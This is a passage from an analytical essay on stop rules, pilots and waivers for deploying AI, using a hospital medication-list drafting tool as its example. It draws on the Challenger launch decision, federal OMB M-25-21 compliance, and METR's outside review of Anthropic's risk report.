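Careful review also takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, the hospital's 10,000 lists would take 750 hours a year, almost half of the 1,670 hours that the drafts were supposed to save doctors. Doctors may even spend longer editing AI replies to patients than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A hospital that has promised its managers large savings will find it hard to give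 pharmacists enough time for careful review.

### The federal exemption for pilots

A hospital that can't settle these questions on paper may want to try the model on one ward. Federal agencies have a special route for this. OMB memo M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices for high-impact AI if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
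- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption waives testing before deployment, the impact assessment and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The fourth condition restores these requirements only where practicable, and OMB doesn't explain who decides what is practicable. An agency could therefore pilot a drafting tool on a ward before completing the tests required for full deployment.

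The third condition may also protect fewer people than it seems to, because only doctors and pharmacists interact with a drafting tool. A patient who takes home the list might never interact with the AI, so a literal reading would not give the patient a choice. A hospital that took consent seriously would ask patients too.

The four conditions do not require a pilot to test anything specific. OMB sets no minimum number of cases, no measure of success and no result that would end the pilot early. A small, short pilot is easier to approve but less likely to reveal a rare failure.

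### What a clean pilot shows

Suppose the hospital tries the model on 200 patients. The table gives the chance that no potentially lethal list reaches any of them:

| Process | Chance of a clean pilot |
|---|---|
| New workflow, pharmacists catch 90% of lethal errors | 88% |
| Present manual process | 67% |
| New workflow, pharmacists catch 60% of lethal errors | 59% |

The pilot would probably have no critical failures in any of the three cases, even the one where the new workflow is more dangerous than the old one. The fact that 200 patients went home safely would therefore be very weak evidence for deployment.

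Even these figures assume that the hospital would notice every lethal list, but a patient might recover, die elsewhere or spot the mistake at home without reporting it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI tool for 7,545 clinic notes over two months but evaluated only 356 of them (4.7%) for errors. If one note in a thousand had contained a dangerous error, the pilot would have produced about seven or eight such notes, with a 70% chance that none were among those evaluated.

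Pilots are much better at revealing common problems. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* explains that test deployments show how well a tool fits a hospital's other systems and ways of working. Within a week or two, the hospital might learn that the model can't read one department's notes or that pharmacists approve most drafts in under 20 seconds. The second finding would be a good reason to doubt the 90% catch rate, even if no patient had been harmed.

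### Running the model in parallel

Parallel running, or shadow mode, lets the hospital learn about the model's errors without giving anyone an AI-drafted list. *Poetic or Prosaic?* describes a health system that used a similar arrangement for replies to patients' messages. Doctors didn't see the AI drafts for a baseline group of messages, and 30 primary-care doctors received drafts in a staged rollout.

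Parallel running can produce far more evidence than a small pilot because it puts no patient at risk. A full year would produce 10,000 drafts at the hospital. If 67 contained a lethal error, the 95% interval for the model's error rate would be about 0.5% to 0.85%, much narrower than the interval from the original test.

Reading 10,000 drafts would be expensive, but software could compare each one with the list the doctor wrote and pass on only those with important differences. Researchers at Dartmouth did something similar with past records. They built a tool to compare AI-generated replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The hospital's comparison would miss any error that both the model and the doctor made, so pharmacists should also read a random sample of the matching lists.

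If pharmacists also reviewed these drafts, with some errors planted in them, the hospital would learn both the model's error rate and the pharmacists' catch rate before any patient depended on the model. The measured catch rate might still be too high, since pharmacists may read more carefully when they know they are being studied, or too low, since they may read less carefully when they know that nobody will use the draft.

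### Staged release and a trigger for withdrawal

If the evidence still favours the new workflow, the hospital can introduce it in stages. It might start on one ward with patients who take no high-risk drugs, and expand only when the results of each stage meet a standard set in advance.

*Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (2026) recommends testing a model on new groups of patients before any live use, then monitoring it, with triggers for retraining set in advance. Retraining is a "revise" decision, so the hospital also needs a trigger for withdrawal. A patient's death would be a poor trigger because withdrawal would come too late to prevent it, and months could pass without a death even if the workflow is worse.

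A better trigger would count near misses. Suppose a second pharmacist checks every list in the first 1,000 cases and finds any lethal error that the first one missed. The hospital withdraws the model if the number of missed errors reaches a limit:

| Limit | Chance of withdrawal if 90% of errors are caught | Chance of withdrawal if 60% are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed error | 49% | 93% |
| 2 missed errors | 14% | 75% |
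| 3 missed errors | 3% | 50% |

A supporter of a hard stop would choose the limit in the first row and accept that the hospital would withdraw a good workflow about half the time. Someone who weighs harms would probably choose the second, which still misses a quarter of the bad workflows. The manual process would have an 86% chance of failing to meet the first limit and a 59% chance of failing to meet the second. The hospital has never applied either limit to its doctors, and it should at least ask why if it thinks one is right for the model.

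The second pharmacist makes this pilot much safer than an ordinary one, but the results apply to a workflow with two checks. If the hospital removes the second check after 1,000 cases, the errors the second pharmacist was catching will start to reach patients.

### When it is reasonable to expose patients

Some things can be learned only in real use, such as how a pharmacist will read the fortieth draft on a busy Friday, or whether doctors will write vaguer notes once a model is turning those notes into lists.

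Exposing patients to a pilot is easiest to defend when the hospital doesn't know which process is safer and has already tested the workflow in ways that put nobody at risk. The study should also be large enough to answer its question. A controlled comparison like the CONCERN study can detect a 7.5% change in the risk of sepsis, which a ward would be very unlikely to notice if it just adopted the tool and watched. Patients should know about the study and be able to refuse, and someone should be able to catch errors before they do harm.

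The hospital doesn't meet these conditions yet. It has seen two potentially lethal drafts and hasn't looked for their cause. A pilot now would expose patients to a failure the hospital already knows about and could study on old records. Once the hospital has fixed the cause, checked the fix on new cases and measured how often its pharmacists catch such errors, a staged release with a second check would be reasonable.

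A pilot is much harder to defend when one failure could kill many people at once. A pharmacist can intercept a bad medication list, but an AI system that helps control a chemical plant might run for ten years and then fail in a way that nobody can stop in time. A three-month pilot would almost certainly end well even if the system was going to fail that way later.

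## Whether stop rules hold under deadlines and commercial pressure

Suppose the hospital has announced that its drafting tool will go live on Monday. On the Thursday before, a pharmacist finds a potentially lethal dose in the last batch of test drafts. A hard stop rule would prevent the launch, but the vendor's discount ends this month and the chief executive has told the board that the project is on time. Somebody will ask whether one draft is enough to trigger the rule.

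If an official can waive the rule, it is only as firm as that official. If nobody can, it may block a launch that should go ahead. Say an epidemic triples the error rate of the manual process, so that about five potentially lethal lists a month reach patients. With pharmacists catching 90% of its lethal errors, the model would let through about one every two months, so each month of blocking it would mean more than four extra dangerous lists. (An epidemic would leave the hospital short of pharmacists too, so the 90% might not hold.)

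Supporters of a hard stop answer that most launches look urgent to the people running them, so a rule with an exception for urgency will rarely stop anything. Those who prefer a named official think someone always makes the exception, so the hospital should at least know who that is. Supporters of weighing worry that a rule nobody can lift encourages staff to relabel the failure instead.

### The O-rings on Challenger

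One of the best-documented cases of a stop rule failing is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which did not involve AI. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported on how NASA had decided to launch.

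NASA had identified this failure in advance. In 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that the second O-ring was a backup. In the same document, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first one failed after pressure had built up. In December 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that it might not, and changed the rating to Criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup.

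Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When tests and flights showed that it did, the shuttle kept flying, and the Presidential Commission found that both organizations had raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

In July 1985 NASA found that gas had eroded a second O-ring, which meant the first had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed. Such a constraint is close to a hard stop, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

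On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly, and that evening they recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify the concern, but he didn't have the data to do so.

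George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its staff left the call to confer, and Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. He told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Half an hour later Thiokol recommended launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

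Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening its staff had tried and failed to prove that it wasn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that they couldn't have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held the next day.

| People | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
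| Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers | Earlier damage to the seals, and the likely effect of cold | Object |
| Thiokol's managers | The engineers' objections | Give or withhold the company's recommendation |
| Mulloy, booster project manager | The constraint, the six waivers and the objections | Waive the constraint |
| Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior | The objections | Tell the officials above him, which he chose not to do |
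| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the top two levels of the launch review | None of this | Stop the launch |

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is good evidence for reporting grave risks to senior people, but it works only if the people below them pass the risks on. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork from the reviews of this flight, including the readiness certificate that a Thiokol manager signed on 9 January.

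The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with a common reading of the story. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she set out to study misconduct and chose three of the most controversial apparent rule violations, but found that all three complied with NASA's rules. She thought the Commission had mistaken a formal waiver process for a reckless habit of ignoring requirements. If Vaughan is right, anyone designing a release gate faces a worse problem than rule-breaking, because NASA's staff could follow the waiver procedure correctly and still gradually weaken the constraint.

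### How the hospital's position differs

The hospital has some advantages over NASA. It can switch the model off after one bad list, and it can run thousands of old records through the model in a few days. By contrast, Boisjoly said he and a colleague had been trying since the previous October to get data on how the O-rings recovered their shape.

Delay also affects safety differently at the hospital. Waiting for warmer weather would have set back NASA's schedule but made the crew safer, while waiting at the hospital keeps patients on a manual process that already produces 20 potentially lethal errors a year. An official who waives the hospital's rule may therefore have a defensible reason, which makes a bad waiver harder to recognise.

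But the hospital's objectors would be in a weaker position than Thiokol's engineers, who could point to black soot between the seals and explain why cold rubber closes a gap slowly. A pharmacist who distrusts a rented language model may have only two bad drafts to show and no explanation of what caused them. A manager who asks that pharmacist to prove the model unsafe will nearly always win the argument. The test rules should therefore state in advance that the people who want to launch must prove the model is safe.

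Repeated waivers without an accident would be as misleading at the hospital as they were at NASA. Suppose the hospital waives its hard stop one month at a time, pharmacists catch only 60% of lethal errors, and one in ten of the errors they miss is fatal. There is about an 80% chance that nobody dies in the first month and a 26% chance that nobody dies in six months. A manager could renew the waiver several times, citing the clean record each time, even though the new workflow was more dangerous than the old one.

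### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

The US government recently set itself a stop rule with a date attached. Under OMB memo M-25-21, federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results that month:

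| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that didn't comply, but its one high-impact use had no completed independent review |
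| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but published no risk levels |
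| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

Agencies did withdraw some uses, most clearly the four at Veterans Affairs, although moving a tool back to pre-deployment is closer to a revise decision than to a stop. Labor didn't say which uses, if any, it had paused or discontinued. FedScoop doesn't connect any of the withdrawals to a failed test or a harmful error, so they show only that the rule can make agencies act on missing safeguards.

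Relabelling is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that drafts emails may never be a principal basis for a decision about anyone, so the new label could well be correct. But outsiders deserve an explanation, because the change took both tools out of the requirements in the month those requirements began to apply. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

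The agencies that posted nothing are a bigger problem for the stop rule. One of them, Homeland Security, was using Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them from biometric databases. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, rejected this as an excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

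The AGO gate never allows a "promote" decision when evidence is missing. The federal deadline seems to have worked in the opposite way for Homeland Security, where the tool stayed in use while the public waited for evidence that it complied. FedScoop mentions no penalty for any agency that missed the date.

### Few recorded waivers

If an agency couldn't meet the deadline, its Chief AI Officer could waive individual practices, but very few seem to have done so. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 compliance plans that agencies published in 2025. Seventeen covered waivers in some form, but no agency stated that it had approved one. Only four confirmed that they had found no use that needed a waiver.

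By April 2026 FedScoop had found one waiver at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean the review wasn't required anyway.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compared four agencies' plans. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington did not expect to issue any, and the small agency was still writing its procedure.

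These low numbers don't prove that the rule is firm. Agencies might need few waivers because they comply, but they might also have relabelled difficult cases, left waivers out of their public inventories, or carried on without asking for one. The published records don't show which explanation is correct, and past compliance gives some reason to doubt the first. Langevin cites a 2023 study of federal AI governance in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions.

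The officials who grant waivers also differ in how much power they have to refuse them. According to Langevin, some Chief AI Officers are career officials with their own expert staff, while others are acting in the post or combine it with an unrelated job. An officer with two jobs and no staff would find it hard to refuse a programme that a department's leadership wanted. At the General Services Administration, waiver requests also go to a board of senior leaders, so one official can't grant them alone, but those leaders may be the people who want the tool.

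### Anthropic's August risk report

Private companies also have to judge whether they have crossed thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the risks of its own systems, and its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the increase.

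The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the wording of the private version differed. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions and calculated from the unpublished figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

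METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration by describing it as "less than two", when "roughly two" would have been more informative.

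The measurement was very uncertain. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Estimates based on benchmark scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the tasks were assumed to be. Because the range is so wide, neither "below two" nor "above two" is a good summary.

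Anthropic has accepted much of this. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, Anthropic stated in its S-1 (a filing companies make before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the same week that METR published its review. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

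The public wording in August was defensible because the central estimate was under two, but a reader who knew only that wording would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did. Similarly, a hospital manager with a limit of 2% and a measured rate of 1.97% could accurately report the measured rate as "below the limit" without disclosing that the true rate could easily be above it.

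This is some evidence that a company's own report can be too reassuring close to a threshold, even when its private analysis is candid. It isn't evidence that Anthropic set out to mislead, because Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the difference. Outside reviewers couldn't have found such a difference at a company that gave them no access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

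The case is much weaker evidence of whether an organisation would deploy an unsafe workflow. The two sides disagreed about the speed of research, not the rate of harmful errors, and both agreed that the risk was low. METR also did not show that anyone had overridden a blocked release. The hospital's staff can learn how to word their test report from this case, but not how often managers ignore such reports.

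### What outside assessors may publish

The discrepancy became known because outsiders had access, and the terms of that access changed quickly during 2026. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it ran without payment and with ten business days of access. METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review of another section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on what the company had chosen to write down.

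Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, announced on 15 October, that gives a METR team access like that of employees. It also lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, including holding no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without a veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

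A developer's power to redact an outside assessment can greatly limit what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

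Some critics think that arrangements like these achieve very little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant that close to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

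Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in the November review. That is some evidence against the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, although public disagreement doesn't force a company to change anything.

The Challenger launch decision suggests that a veto is of little use if the person or company holding it isn't independent. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation not to launch, but it was a contractor with an unhappy customer, and its managers gave way in half an hour. A hospital choosing an outside reviewer should therefore check who pays the reviewer and who can end the contract, as well as what the reviewer can formally block.

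### Criteria fixed before the results

The simplest protection against pressure is to write down the pass criteria before anyone sees the results. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) tried this on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, splitting the work into 17 units and fixing the tools, criteria and role of AI for each before the run. An AI system wrote the program that generated the part's shape, and it passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt.

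Engineers estimate stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small pieces, and they trust the result only if it stops changing much as the mesh gets finer. Tan had specified in advance what evidence the analysis would need to show this. The calculated stresses looked good, but the evidence was insufficient for some criteria, so those criteria did not pass and went to engineering judgement.

The hospital's equivalent would be a rule that it can't launch until someone has measured the pharmacists' catch rate. Finding no lethal errors in 300 drafts the week before launch wouldn't make up for a missing measurement. The rule also sets the burden of proof, which Thiokol's managers let NASA reverse.

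Tan's case is a demonstration by the framework's own author, with no customer waiting for the wing, so it can't show that the rule would hold under a deadline. An organisation can also change criteria it wrote itself. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. A company can have good reasons to improve a definition, but doing so makes its reports harder to compare. The hospital could apply changes to its criteria only from the next round of tests.

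Some requirements will also turn out to be unnecessary. If the hospital required a measured catch rate for a harmless tool that formats appointment letters, someone should be able to waive it. Tan refers unresolved criteria to an authorised person, which leaves room for such exceptions, but warns that recorded acceptance does not establish that the result is correct.

### Waivers with limits

Expiry dates are a common way to keep waivers from becoming permanent. M-25-21 requires yearly recertification, which is slow for a dangerous tool. At a 60% catch rate, the hospital would send out about 27 potentially lethal lists before the first review.

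Short waivers alone don't solve the problem. Mulloy waived the launch constraint for one flight after another, and nothing made later waivers harder to get than the first. The hospital could allow one 30-day waiver, during which a second pharmacist checks every list. Renewing it would require a more senior signature and new evidence, which couldn't simply be that nothing had gone wrong so far.

The person who can lift the block should also not be responsible for the launch date. Mulloy could waive a constraint on his own project's boosters. In a small organisation, the project lead may be the only person who knows enough to decide, but could at least be required to get agreement from the head of pharmacy, who would have to deal with the consequences.

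Independent review helps only if the reviewer's objection reaches the person making the decision. Thiokol's engineers had reviewed the evidence and objected clearly, but their objection never reached the top officials, Moore and Aldrich. A simple fix would be to let any reviewer send one page directly to the chief executive, who could still decide to launch but would know about the objection.

Publishing the reasons is probably the best remedy for the effort it takes. FedScoop could report the relabelled tools because agencies have to publish their inventories, and readers can now ask the Energy Department why it changed the labels. The published reasons need not include anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. The hospital could publish the type of failure, the name of the official, the expected benefit and the expiry date without revealing the vendor's code. Publication does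 little about organisations that publish nothing, so a missing entry should automatically suspend the use of a tool.

None of these measures is backed by good data on outcomes. The case for them rests on accidents and near-misses they might have prevented, and studying only accidents leaves out the cases where a stop rule was waived and things turned out well.

### Data on waivers and later harm

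A register of blocked launches could supply the missing evidence. Each entry would record the failure, who asked for a waiver, who granted or refused it, and how close the launch date was. The organisation would then track the system for a year or two and count the cases of serious harm. Refusals matter as much as approvals, because if officials had granted all of the last 100 requests, the organisation would know that its hard stop had become a formality.

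The register should also track the workflows that stayed blocked. If the old process harmed more patients than the new one would have, the block was a mistake, and supporters of weighing would have evidence for their view. Running the blocked model in shadow mode could provide the comparison.

To study the effect of waivers, researchers could compare systems that narrowly failed a test and went ahead under a waiver with systems that narrowly passed. This would be fairer than comparing all systems with and without waivers, which would be misleading because officials might grant waivers mostly to the safest systems or mostly to the most urgent ones. If serious harm followed in 5% of the passes and 10% of the waivers, researchers would need about 435 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

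Federal agencies already report their waivers to the Office of Management and Budget, so half of the register exists in principle. Recording the harm that followed would take more work. With only one waiver visible in the April inventories, the register would also take a very long time to reach 435 entries. Hospitals, banks and software companies together presumably override far more than 435 blocks each year, but few of them have any reason to publish the results.
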